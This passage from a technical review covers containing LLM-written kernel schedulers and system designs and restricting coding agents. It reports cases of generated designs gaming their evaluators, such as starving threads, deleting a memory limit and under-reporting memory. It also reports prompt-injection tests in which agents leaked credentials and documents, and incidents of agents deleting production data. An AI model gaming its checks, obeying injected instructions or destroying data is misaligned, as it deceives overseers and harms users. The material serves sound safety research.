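The verifier still rejects some safe programs because it tracks the range of each value separately and can miss how two values are related. Similarly, C3's verifier could not prove that x − x is always zero.

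Language models often break these rules. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, had a model write 100 congestion control policies for Linux. The model filled in a single function that calculates the congestion window, and fixed code handled the rest. Of the 100 policies, 63 passed the verifier on the first attempt, and another 19 passed after the model saw the error messages. Common mistakes were using floating-point arithmetic and dividing without checking for zero. When the same team asked for web-caching policies, which run outside the kernel, 92% compiled on the first attempt.

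### Replacing the scheduler, with a way back

Since version 6.12, Linux has included sched_ext, which lets an eBPF program act as the scheduler. The program can choose which processor a task should run on, which queue it joins and how long its turn lasts. The kernel still switches between tasks. The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* page explains that the kernel ignores an invalid choice, such as a processor the task isn't allowed to use.

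As in Simplex, the kernel has a trusted fallback. It restores its default scheduler if it detects an error, if a runnable task stalls, or if someone presses a special key combination.

Vernet (2022) wrote the original *sched_ext* watchdog, which detects stalls. The kernel records when each task becomes ready to run, and the watchdog periodically looks for tasks that have waited too long. The default limit is 30 seconds, which a scheduler's author can shorten but not extend. Because a bad scheduler could also keep the watchdog from running, the kernel's regular timer checks that the watchdog is still active.

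The watchdog checks the waiting tasks at intervals of half the time limit. With the default limit, a task that becomes ready just after a check could wait about 45 seconds before the watchdog reacts. A task that gets a brief turn every 29 seconds would never trigger it, because the count starts again whenever the task runs. The watchdog can therefore end a complete stall but can't ensure tasks get a fair share of the processor.

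A later change by the kernel developer Heo deals with hard lockups, in which a processor stops responding altogether. The kernel usually crashes the machine when this happens. With the change, it first tries to remove the eBPF scheduler, which could prevent the crash but may only delay it by one checking period.

### What an agent needs besides the verifier

In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested what an agent could do without special tools. They gave Claude Code an empty folder and full permissions and asked it for a simple eBPF scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. One of three attempts succeeded, taking 33 minutes and costing $6. Another produced only pseudocode, and the third produced a program for recording scheduler activity. The agent needed administrator rights and could have crashed the machine while testing its code.

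Their system, SchedCP, gives agents a set of tools instead of administrator rights. An agent can request measurements of a workload, search a library of existing schedulers, and submit new code or settings for validation. Validation has three stages:

1. The eBPF verifier checks memory safety and termination.
2. A static analysis made for schedulers looks for starvation and unfairness, which the eBPF verifier doesn't check.
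3. SchedCP runs the scheduler in a small virtual machine to test its correctness and speed.

If the scheduler passes, SchedCP authorizes a trial deployment and reverts it if performance drops. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many bad schedulers each stage catches, so it is unclear how much the extra stages help.

SchedCP's largest reported gain on a real task was in compiling the Linux kernel, which ran 1.79 times as fast as under the default scheduler. The agent achieved this by choosing and configuring existing schedulers, not by writing a new one. For batches of 39 short jobs and one long job, it wrote a scheduler that starts the longest job first, which reduced average latency by 20%. Generating a scheduler took about 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45.

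### A rule against starving background work

*MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a scheduler for one foreground program, such as a web server, running alongside one background job. A scheduler can make one program faster by neglecting all the others. The paper treats this as a form of reward hacking, and the system's acceptance rule limits it.

MorphSched first measures both programs under Linux's default scheduler. The model then describes a scheduling strategy in a structured plan, and MorphSched sets the data formats that the scheduler's two halves will share. One half runs in the kernel as eBPF code, and the other is a control program written in Rust. The model may write only four files inside a fixed framework. It repairs the code when the compiler or verifier reports errors, and changes the strategy when performance is poor.

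For a foreground program that needs quick responses, the acceptance rule uses two quantities:

foreground violation = max(0, (L − L\*) / L\*)

background shortfall = max(0, (ρB₀ − B) / B₀)

L is the foreground program's 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish. L\* is the target, set as a fraction of the latency under the default scheduler. B is the amount of background work done per second, B₀ is that rate under the default scheduler, and ρ is the share of B₀ that the new scheduler must preserve. MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if both quantities are zero.

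Suppose the latency target is 8 milliseconds and the background job must keep at least 85% of its speed. A scheduler that cuts latency to 5 milliseconds but slows the background job to 40% of its speed has a shortfall of 0.45, so MorphSched rejects it. A scheduler with a latency of 7.5 milliseconds that keeps the background job at 90% of its speed passes. When MorphSched ranks candidates during the search, it also adds a small bonus for the total work done, but the penalties for breaking either condition are much larger.

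Zhang and colleagues tested four foreground programs on five machines, running each program alone and beside each of five background jobs, for a total of 120 configurations. The generated schedulers improved the main foreground measure in every configuration, by 26.5% on average and at most 87.3%. That measure was 99th-percentile latency for three of the programs and the amount of work done for the fourth.

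In one case, Redis, an in-memory database, ran in the foreground while a background job kept the processors busy with calculations. The generated scheduler gave Redis a limited priority boost when it had work to do and penalized the background job only while Redis was active. The 99th-percentile latency fell from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, and the background job kept 89.2% of its speed.

In a sample of cases, MorphSched accepted 24 of 69 attempts, while 33 missed the performance target and 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier. If no attempt in a case met the acceptance rule, Zhang and colleagues used the one with the best score, so the average result may include schedulers that did not meet it. The sample averaged 2.87 attempts per case, which implies 24 cases, so every case in the sample may have ended with an accepted scheduler.

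Average latency, which was not the target, got worse by as much as 8.7% in some configurations. Hand-written schedulers were sometimes better than MorphSched's. With Redis and the calculation job, two of the five that Zhang and colleagues tested gave lower latency.

The rule protects only the background job that MorphSched measures. Other tasks on the machine could slow down without affecting either quantity, although the watchdog would still detect a complete stall. Zhang and colleagues say that their checks aren't a formal proof and that production use would need longer stress tests and further safeguards.

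### Choosing among policies already loaded

SchedCP and MorphSched have to compile and verify each new scheduler, which takes too long if the workload changes from one second to the next. *AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) does that work at the start, loading a small library of eBPF policies that the verifier has already accepted. After that, the agent can only write an integer, which selects the policy the kernel runs.

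A typical switch takes 920 nanoseconds. If the agent writes a number that matches no policy, the kernel falls back to its ordinary method of choosing a processor. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh tested this by selecting an empty slot, and the kernel fell back correctly on all 60,217 lookups.

This protection was useful because a language model with half a billion parameters gave invalid answers in 16 of 48 decisions, including "0.3" when asked to choose between policies 0 and 1. With a stronger prompt, models of up to 3 billion parameters gave valid numbers, but each gave the same number for high and low load, so it was right only half the time. The fixed list kept bad answers from causing unsafe behaviour but didn't improve the choices.

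Switching policies could still help if something else made the decisions. In a test with a language-model server and background jobs, Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh switched policies using advance knowledge of when requests would surge. The server responded about as quickly as under the policy designed for fast responses, and the background jobs completed 97% as much work as under the policy designed for them. A perfect decision-maker could achieve these results, but the tested models fell far short of them.

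### What the verifier proves

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) lists the properties that eBPF verification is meant to ensure. A program must stay within its permitted memory, use data as the correct type, release the resources it takes, finish running, and not overflow the kernel's small stack. All five are meant to prevent errors that could crash or hang the kernel. They apply to any policy a language model writes, including one written to exploit a badly chosen score.

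These guarantees depend on the checking code being correct. *Keel* examines an add-on that lets the kernel accept proofs for safe programs that the verifier would otherwise reject. It reports 13 bugs in the add-on's proof checker, some of which could let unsafe programs through, and presents a formally verified replacement.

*Safe and Efficient Remote Application Code Execution on Disaggregated NVM Storage* (2020) points out that a program that provably terminates can still take a very long time. Limits on program size and loops help, but they don't guarantee that a scheduler will decide quickly enough to be useful.

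The verifier also does not check whether a policy's decisions are good. Dwivedula and colleagues took the congestion control policies that compiled and ran them on an emulated network link. Some used 98% of the available bandwidth and others only 23%. Average queuing delays ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds.

A verified scheduler can do far worse than the one it replaces. In *Polymorph*, Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (2026) ran a database beside batch jobs that kept the processors busy. Under Linux's default scheduler, the database's 99th-percentile latency was 17.9 milliseconds. Under sched_ext's default policy, which runs tasks in order of arrival for up to 20 milliseconds each, the latency was 10,159 milliseconds. The database kept waiting for batch jobs and fell further behind. Each of these waits was probably far too short to trigger the watchdog.

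Sysman and colleagues also had a coding agent write a scheduler and improve it over many attempts on four workloads. One workload had 11 threads that were always busy and 44 that computed briefly and then slept, but the score counted only the busy threads' work. The agent's scheduler raised the score by almost stopping the other 44. This scheduler had passed the verifier, and nearly stopping a thread doesn't violate memory safety or prevent the scheduler's code from finishing.

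In a second approach, the agent wrote one scheduler with adjustable settings. Every two seconds, a simple program chose among three combinations of those settings, using only system measurements such as how busy the processors were. On the four workloads used in development, the first scheduler improved on Linux's default by an average of 3.95 times, compared with 3.08 times for the adjustable one. On two workloads that neither agent had seen, the schedulers performed about equally, with improvements of 2.16 times for the first and 2.19 times for the adjustable one.

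## Simulators as judges of machine-written designs

Magellan could build a real compiler and a real application to score each inlining policy. Many other systems take too long to test this way. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (Cheng, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PostgreSQL's buffer manager, which decides which pages of data to keep in memory. Testing one new policy takes three minutes of recompiling, 30 minutes of loading data and 30 minutes of running queries. A search that tried 300 policies would take about 13 days.

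Researchers therefore usually score candidates in a simulator, a program that imitates the system and predicts how it would perform. A simulator for a load balancer, for example, can add up the work each machine would receive without doing it. Simulators can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system and are often short enough for a language model to read in full.

### The search loop

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, call this kind of search "AI-driven research for systems". The search uses the same loop of writing, scoring and selecting as AlphaEvolve. The evaluator runs each design on a fixed set of workloads, usually in a simulator, and may return comments with the score. The next prompt includes some earlier designs with their scores, and sometimes the simulator's code.

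The loop automates designing and testing solutions, which together took up just over 40% of research time in a survey of 31 PhD students. People still choose the problem and build the evaluator.

The October paper mostly used one open-source version of the loop. The December follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025), compared three versions on ten problems, with up to 100 rounds per run.

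### Two case studies

One problem is deciding where to place the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks (the experts) and uses only a few for each piece of text. Some experts are busier than others, so the serving system (the software that runs the model for users) copies the busy ones and spreads the copies across GPUs. It has to work out a new placement whenever the load shifts.

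An open-source method from the AI company DeepSeek, which assigns each expert in turn to the least-loaded GPU, took 540 milliseconds in the October tests. An unpublished version from a leading AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds. The October search found a method that took 3.7 milliseconds, and the December search found one that took 1.51 milliseconds, about 13 times as fast as the lab's version, and balanced the load equally well. The December method sorts the experts by load and assigns them to the GPUs in order, reversing direction after each pass. With two GPUs and loads of 8, 7, 6 and 5, the first GPU gets 8 and 5 and the second gets 7 and 6, so each has 13.

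The simulator for this problem had only 168 lines of code. It predicted how evenly the work would be spread, but the evaluator timed the placement method itself, so the speedup doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy.

The second problem depends more on simulation. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, for 60–90% less than the regular price, but can take them back at any time. A job that loses its machine also loses time setting up on another. The task is to finish each job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, takes any available spot instance when a job falls behind schedule, even one that will soon disappear. The evolved policy tracks how long spot instances have been lasting. If they seem unreliable, it waits or pays for a regular machine.

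In the December simulations, the best evolved policies cost 6% less than Uniform Progress on average and met every deadline. Replaying the past availability of spare machines is probably a fair test here, because one job hardly affects how many a cloud company has. But the search was unreliable. Cheng, Liu and colleagues tried six combinations of search method and language model, and four of them produced policies that cost more than Uniform Progress on average.

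### How searches exploit the evaluator

The October paper uses a language model to classify failures in 420 records of searches. About a third of the failures were programs that crashed, didn't fit the evaluator or ran out of resources. In roughly half, the search stalled, for example by producing near-copies of the same design. In the rest, the program ran but was flawed, sometimes because it exploited a loophole in the evaluator.

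In the expert-placement problem, one design achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert. In a problem about fitting models into GPU memory, another design deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued running. A third design left out some of the data it was meant to send between clouds, which cut the cost of the transfer by 90%.

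The last two designs were possible because the model could rewrite the whole file. Cheng, Liu and colleagues found that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler with full rewrites than with edits confined to a designated region. If the memory limit is outside that region, the model can't remove it, so the evaluator doesn't have to check that it's still there. They recommend starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

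Other teams have found similar loopholes. *Vulcan* (2025) describes 50 generated caching policies that all under-reported the memory they used for their own records, which accounted for part of their apparent gains of 3–5.1% over a simple baseline. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), two policies that were supposed to discard part of a language model's stored context kept all of it, because a small edit had removed the truncation step. With that step restored, they scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.5 for a rival policy.

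Cheng, Liu and colleagues conclude that the quality of a search is limited by the quality of its evaluator. They say evaluators should be fast, cover varied workloads, and model the behaviour that matters for the problem. To make loopholes harder to exploit, they recommend combining several measures and adding tests designed to expose cheating. These precautions help less when a design follows the rules but the simulator mispredicts its performance.

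### When a simulator error changes the winner

Every simulator leaves something out. Whether the omission matters depends on how differently it affects the candidate designs. Suppose a simulator predicts that requests take 80 milliseconds under design A and 90 under design B.

| What the simulator leaves out | A's real time | B's real time | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms of preparation for every request | 100 ms | 110 ms | A |
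| 5 ms per network transfer; A makes 4 and B makes 1 | 100 ms | 95 ms | B |
| 5 ms per network transfer; A makes 2 and B makes 1 | 90 ms | 95 ms | A |

In the first row, both predictions are 20 milliseconds too low, and A is still faster by 10. In the second, the simulator underestimates A by 20 milliseconds and B by only 5. The difference of 15 is larger than A's predicted lead, so the ranking reverses. The third row has the same omission as the second, but its workload has fewer transfers, and A stays ahead.

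Cheng, Ng and colleagues compared two methods for choosing database indexes. By the optimizer's estimates, the first reduced the cost of the queries by 49.7% and the second by 42.6%. When the team ran the queries, however, the first had 8% worse latency than the second. The optimizer calculates its estimates as if every page came from disk, although many are already in memory.

A search tends to select designs whose costs the simulator underestimates, as with QO-Advisor's cost estimates. Small gains are especially doubtful for this reason. In *AgentServeSim* (2026), a search for a better scheduler for AI agents' requests cut the simulated completion time from 2,619 to 2,546 seconds, or 2.8%. A 3% error in the new scheduler's favour would explain that gain.

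Larger gains in simulation are more likely to hold up on real hardware. In *Glia*, Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) had AI agents design a router that decides which GPU should handle each request to a language model. In simulation, the router cut the average completion time by more than half compared with sending each request to the GPU with the shortest queue. When the team tested it on four real GPUs, the results differed from the simulator's, but the router still beat every baseline.

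### Can language models tell when an error matters?

An AI agent running such a search needs to know when to distrust its simulator. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested this in November with a simulator of language-model serving. They treated the original simulator as correct and made seven faulty copies of it, each with one planted error. One error made the simulator calculate a batch's load from its largest request alone, instead of adding up the load from every request.

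In each problem, a model reads four candidate designs, a description of the real system, the workload, and the faulty simulator's code and predictions. It then picks the design it predicts will be fastest. The 58 problems form 29 pairs. Both problems in a pair have the same designs, planted error and recommendation from the faulty simulator, but different workloads. In the correct simulator, the recommended design is fastest on one workload (an "upheld" problem), and a different design is fastest on the other (an "overturned" problem).

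One pair concerns which GPU should generate the answer after a GPU has read the prompt. The system can use the same GPU or move the stored context to a less busy one. Transfers that leave a GPU at the same time share its network connection, but the faulty simulator gives each its own, so they never wait for each other. The table shows the time within which 95% of requests finish. The other two designs were slower on both workloads.

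| Design | Upheld: faulty simulator | Upheld: correct | Overturned: faulty simulator | Overturned: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the least busy GPU | 2.83 s | 3.03 s | 1.65 s | 2.06 s |
| Stay on the same GPU | 3.47 s | 3.47 s | 1.82 s | 1.82 s |

The second workload moves about twice as much data per transfer, so the missing delay is large enough to change the winner.

The judgment score is the average of a model's accuracy on the two kinds of problem:

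judgment = (accuracy on upheld problems + accuracy on overturned problems) / 2

A model that always trusts the faulty simulator gets every upheld problem right and every overturned one wrong, so it scores 50. Guessing at random among the four designs scores 25 on average. Hwang and colleagues tested thirteen models, running each problem three times. These are some of the final results, in percent:

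| Model | Upheld | Overturned | Judgment | Judgment with the correct simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 | 100 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 66 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 63 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 49 | 97 |
| Always trusting the simulator | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

With a faulty simulator, two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, came fairly close to their scores with the correct one. The other eleven scored between 49 and 67. A faulty simulator was still better than none, since the models scored between 20 and 37 without any simulator.

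The models still chose the wrong design about a quarter of the time after identifying the planted error (319 of 1,238 responses). They kept the faulty recommendation in 190 of these responses, rejected a correct recommendation in 102, and replaced a wrong design with another wrong one in 27. GPT-6.1 Sol made 21 such errors, 18 of them by rejecting a correct recommendation.

Estimating the size of the effect seems to help. On the upheld problem in the example, GPT-6.1 Sol calculated that sharing the connection would raise the time from 2.83 to about 3.03 seconds, and kept the recommendation because it was still the fastest option. Gemini 3.8 Flash noticed the same error but called the congestion severe without estimating it, and switched to the slower design. On the overturned problem, Gemini estimated the delay and chose correctly.

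Telling models to look for errors had mixed effects. When Hwang and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code against the system description, it solved 59 of 87 overturned problems, up from 34, but its correct answers on upheld problems fell from 76 to 60. The same instruction led a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to notice the planted error 50% more often but make slightly fewer correct choices overall.

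All the scores above were measured after a review turn, in which the researchers asked each model to reconsider its choice and name any flaw in the simulator that mattered. Across the thirteen models, the review corrected 179 choices and introduced 50 new errors. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment score by 12 points, with 31 corrections and 10 new errors, but GPT-5.6 Terra's by 1 point, with 17 corrections and 15 new errors. Some of the benefit may have come from reading more, since GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at the faulty code in 4% of its first turns but in 80% of conversations by the end of the review.

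The planted errors are probably easier to find than many real ones, because a model can detect them by comparing the code with an accurate description of the system. Real simulators may omit behaviour that nobody has written down. The "correct" answers also come from a simulator, so a high score doesn't show that a model would choose the fastest design on real hardware.

### Using a few real tests

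A high score in a simulator shows only that a design works well in simulation. Checking whether it works well in practice requires the real system, where each test takes longer and measurements are noisy, as they were in trial runs of database plans. Cheng, Liu and colleagues therefore suggest cascading evaluators, in which a fast model eliminates most candidates, more detailed simulators test those that remain, and only the finalists run on the real system. Testing ten finalists for PostgreSQL's buffer manager would take less than half a day.

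Real tests can also improve the simulator. Cheng, Ng and colleagues took the best policies from their simulated searches, ran them in PostgreSQL, and had a language model revise the simulator based on the results. Early versions counted only how often a page was already in memory. The real runs showed that these versions overrated policies that evicted many modified pages, because a modified page must first be written to disk, which takes about 200 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary sequential read. After five rounds of revision, the best policy found pages in memory up to 19.8% more often in the real PostgreSQL than the best existing policy did, and cut disk traffic by up to 11.4%.

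Testing only the finalists can't recover a good design that the simulator prevented the search from finding. The team's first simulator left out how far each running query had read through its tables, so no policy could use that information to predict which pages the query would need next. The researchers solved this by giving the language model the code and real results of several existing policies, including some that relied on this information, so that it would add the missing information to the simulator.

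## Limiting what a general coding agent can do

The language models in earlier sections mostly wrote code that an evaluator scored before anyone relied on it. A general coding agent also takes actions as it works, usually with access to a shell for running commands, the user's files, a network connection, and credentials such as passwords and access tokens. This access lets it fix a bug, but also lets it delete a company's database by mistake.

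### No list of harmless actions

A coding agent lacks nearly every property that makes an inlining policy easy to contain:

| | Inlining policy | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | "Inline" or "do not inline" | Any command or program |
| What an output can affect | The program being compiled | Files, databases, servers, other people's work |
| One allowed action | Preserves the program's meaning | May be harmless or harmful, depending on its target |
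| Many allowed actions | Still preserve the meaning, by induction | May cause harm that no single action would |
| Going back | Recompile with the old heuristic | Sometimes impossible |

Deleting old branches (separate lines of development) is routine on a developer's own machine, but on a shared server it may destroy colleagues' work. An operating system checks whether the user may run a command, and the agent generally has the user's permissions. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that no existing operating system distinguishes reversible operations from irreversible ones or requires extra authorization for irreversible ones. Engineers also can't list an agent's permissions in advance, because the agent works out which services it needs as it goes.

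Actions that are harmless on their own can be harmful in sequence. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* describes a program that reads a private login key, connects to another machine and runs a command there. Many legitimate programs do each of these things, but the sequence may come from an intruder moving through a company's network. Linux's standard filter for requests to the kernel doesn't keep track of earlier requests, so it can only block all such connections or none. The paper's monitor keeps track of the earlier steps and blocks only the last one, but someone still has to think of each harmful sequence beforehand.

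The induction argument for inlining requires every allowed step to be safe in any state earlier steps might produce. Shell commands don't meet this condition, so engineers try to limit how much damage the agent can do.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The operating system lets commands change files only in the working directory, and a proxy outside the sandbox connects commands only to approved servers. The same limits apply to any program that a command starts.

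The network and file limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, an agent could send the user's private keys to a stranger. Without the file limit, it could change files outside the sandbox and gain network access that way. Anthropic's main concern here is prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks the agent by planting instructions in a file or web page.

If the sandbox has no bugs, its limits hold whatever the model outputs, just as the limits on an inlining policy do. But they restrict only where the agent can act. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent can still damage a project it is allowed to edit, and can leak any data it can read if it has network access. The shell sandbox also doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in file tools or external tools, which run directly on the user's machine unless the user isolates the whole agent.

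An approved server can also do more than the person who approved it intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, which was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers because it can't run without them. Following instructions in a malicious file, the agent uploaded the user's documents to those servers using an attacker's account key. The proxy checked the destination and let the documents through. Anthropic's new proxy also checks that each request carries the session's own token.

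Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task requires. In Claude Code's web version, the sandbox never contains the user's real git credentials. The agent uses a limited credential to send changes to a proxy, which checks, for example, that they are going to the agreed branch, and then attaches the real credentials. Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, or as writable but without permission to delete.

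These limits still work when nobody recognizes a request as dangerous. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking whether the user had asked for the action couldn't help, because the employee's prompt did ask for it. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking connections to the server would have stopped it.

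### Asking a person or a classifier

Another approach is to have someone approve each risky action. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and most commands, and users approved about 93% of the requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired for a coding study, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

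Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, which is itself a language model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that can't change anything run without a check. Edits inside the project directory do too, because developers can review and reverse them through version control. The classifier checks every other action, including shell commands, before it runs. It has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data irreversibly, sending data outside, turning off logs and skipping reviews.

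The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and text planted in tool output can't reach it directly. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
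|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" actions go beyond what the user authorized, such as using a credential the agent happened to find. The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

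The classifier blocked far more of the testers' dangerous commands than the testers did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped 6 of the commands it allowed, so 110 would have passed both. The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

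*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a much higher miss rate. It tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was deliberately ambiguous. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions across 128 scenarios. Many were file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. The 81% doesn't contradict the 17%, because these scenarios are harder than ordinary work. But the result shows that exempting project files is risky when those files control live servers.

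Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Production data lost to agents

Agents have repeatedly damaged production systems, the live systems that customers or staff depend on. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for the test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. The agent's access did not follow the principle of least privilege. If it had held credentials for only the test database, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

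In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that an agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. Whoever was at fault, the agent was evidently able to delete production data without approval. A credential without permission to delete would have prevented the loss, and a delay before deletions became final would have left time to reverse it.

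Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. The agent could have worked on a copy instead.

These are press reports, and outsiders can't check every detail. But Anthropic's own incident log has similar entries, including an attempt to change the structure of a production database and the deletion of shared git branches after the agent misread an instruction.

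### Undo as a fallback

For a coding agent, the closest equivalent of a fallback policy is to restore the state from before its actions.

The simplest method is a snapshot, a saved copy of the files or database. Restoring it loses every change made since, so if an agent corrupts a shop's database at 6 p.m. and the last snapshot is from midnight, the shop loses 18 hours of orders. The agent also mustn't be able to delete the snapshots. Staged deployment limits the damage by applying a change to a few machines first. If a bad change reaches 20 of 2,000 servers before anyone notices, the other 1,980 keep working. As with runtime monitors, the harm grows until someone detects it. Staging also doesn't help if all the servers share one database.

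*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) limits agents that repair cloud services more systematically. Agents that detect and diagnose failures have read-only access. A mitigation agent may make changes, but only ones that the system can undo. STRATUS rejects other actions or replaces them with reversible ones, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent tries to delete it.

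The mitigation agent works in transactions, groups of at most 20 commands that the system keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. STRATUS records the current state and a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity.
2. The agent runs its commands.
3. If the score is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the changes in order, starting with the latest.

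Moving work off a faulty machine might raise the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS would keep that change. Installing a bad software version might raise the score from 15 to 30, and STRATUS would undo the installation, returning the score to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the score between transactions never exceeds its starting value. Each transaction either leaves the score no higher or restores the earlier state. Unlike the proof for inlining, this one allows harmful actions because it relies on undoing them. The proof assumes that undo restores the state exactly and that no other agent makes changes at the same time.

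The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a transaction, when customers may experience the state that scored 30. The score can also miss damage that triggers no alert, such as corrupted records. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fully undoing an action is difficult when it changes an application's own data or affects outside systems.

On two benchmarks of cloud failures, STRATUS fixed problems at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to undo, a safeguard that also lets the agent try another repair after a failed one. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) finds other cloud agents in production use, but cautions that every report comes from the operator that built the agent.

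### When stopping isn't safe

Blocking an action is a good fallback only if doing nothing is safe. An agent that stops halfway through converting a database may leave it unusable. *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper by Pandya, Bland and colleagues at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, gives the example of a car heading for an obstacle. If a guardrail merely refuses the agent's steering command, the car crashes.

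The ReGuard guardrail predicts whether it could still avoid failure after the agent's proposed action. If not, it substitutes its own action. Simplex similarly switches to a simple controller while that controller can still recover, but ReGuard learns both the prediction and the recovery by trial and error in a simulator.

One of the tests shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. A shopping agent has a cart of seven items worth $469.89, a budget of $50, and time to remove five items. The unguarded agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal brought the total closer to the budget, but the remaining items cost $34.00, $209.99, $101.99 and $16.99, so with two removals left, the cheapest possible cart was $50.99. A check on each step's immediate effect would have allowed the third removal, even though it made failure unavoidable.

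ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. The best of three small models without ReGuard met it from five, and GPT-4o met it from seven with no special training. In a driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 22–40% for five general-purpose models prompted to do the same job. A version that received exact positions instead of text descriptions succeeded in 85.2% of runs.

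ReGuard was often overconfident, predicting only 56% of the cases where its recovery would fail. Training also needs a simulator that shows the real consequences of actions, and Pandya and colleagues note that many fields lack one. They didn't test coding agents.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

Some designs narrow the action space for each task. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, in which one model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any outside data. A second model reads emails and web pages but can't use tools. Trusted code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. A malicious email can still supply a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the program.

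According to *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL lowers task success by several percentage points and uses 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Later designs lose varying amounts. *Sapien* (2026) has a model write a policy for each task and completes 1–5 fewer of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging work. Most of the losses occur because the model hasn't seen the data when it writes the policy and guesses wrongly about what the task will require. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) reports the same weakness in plans written in advance.

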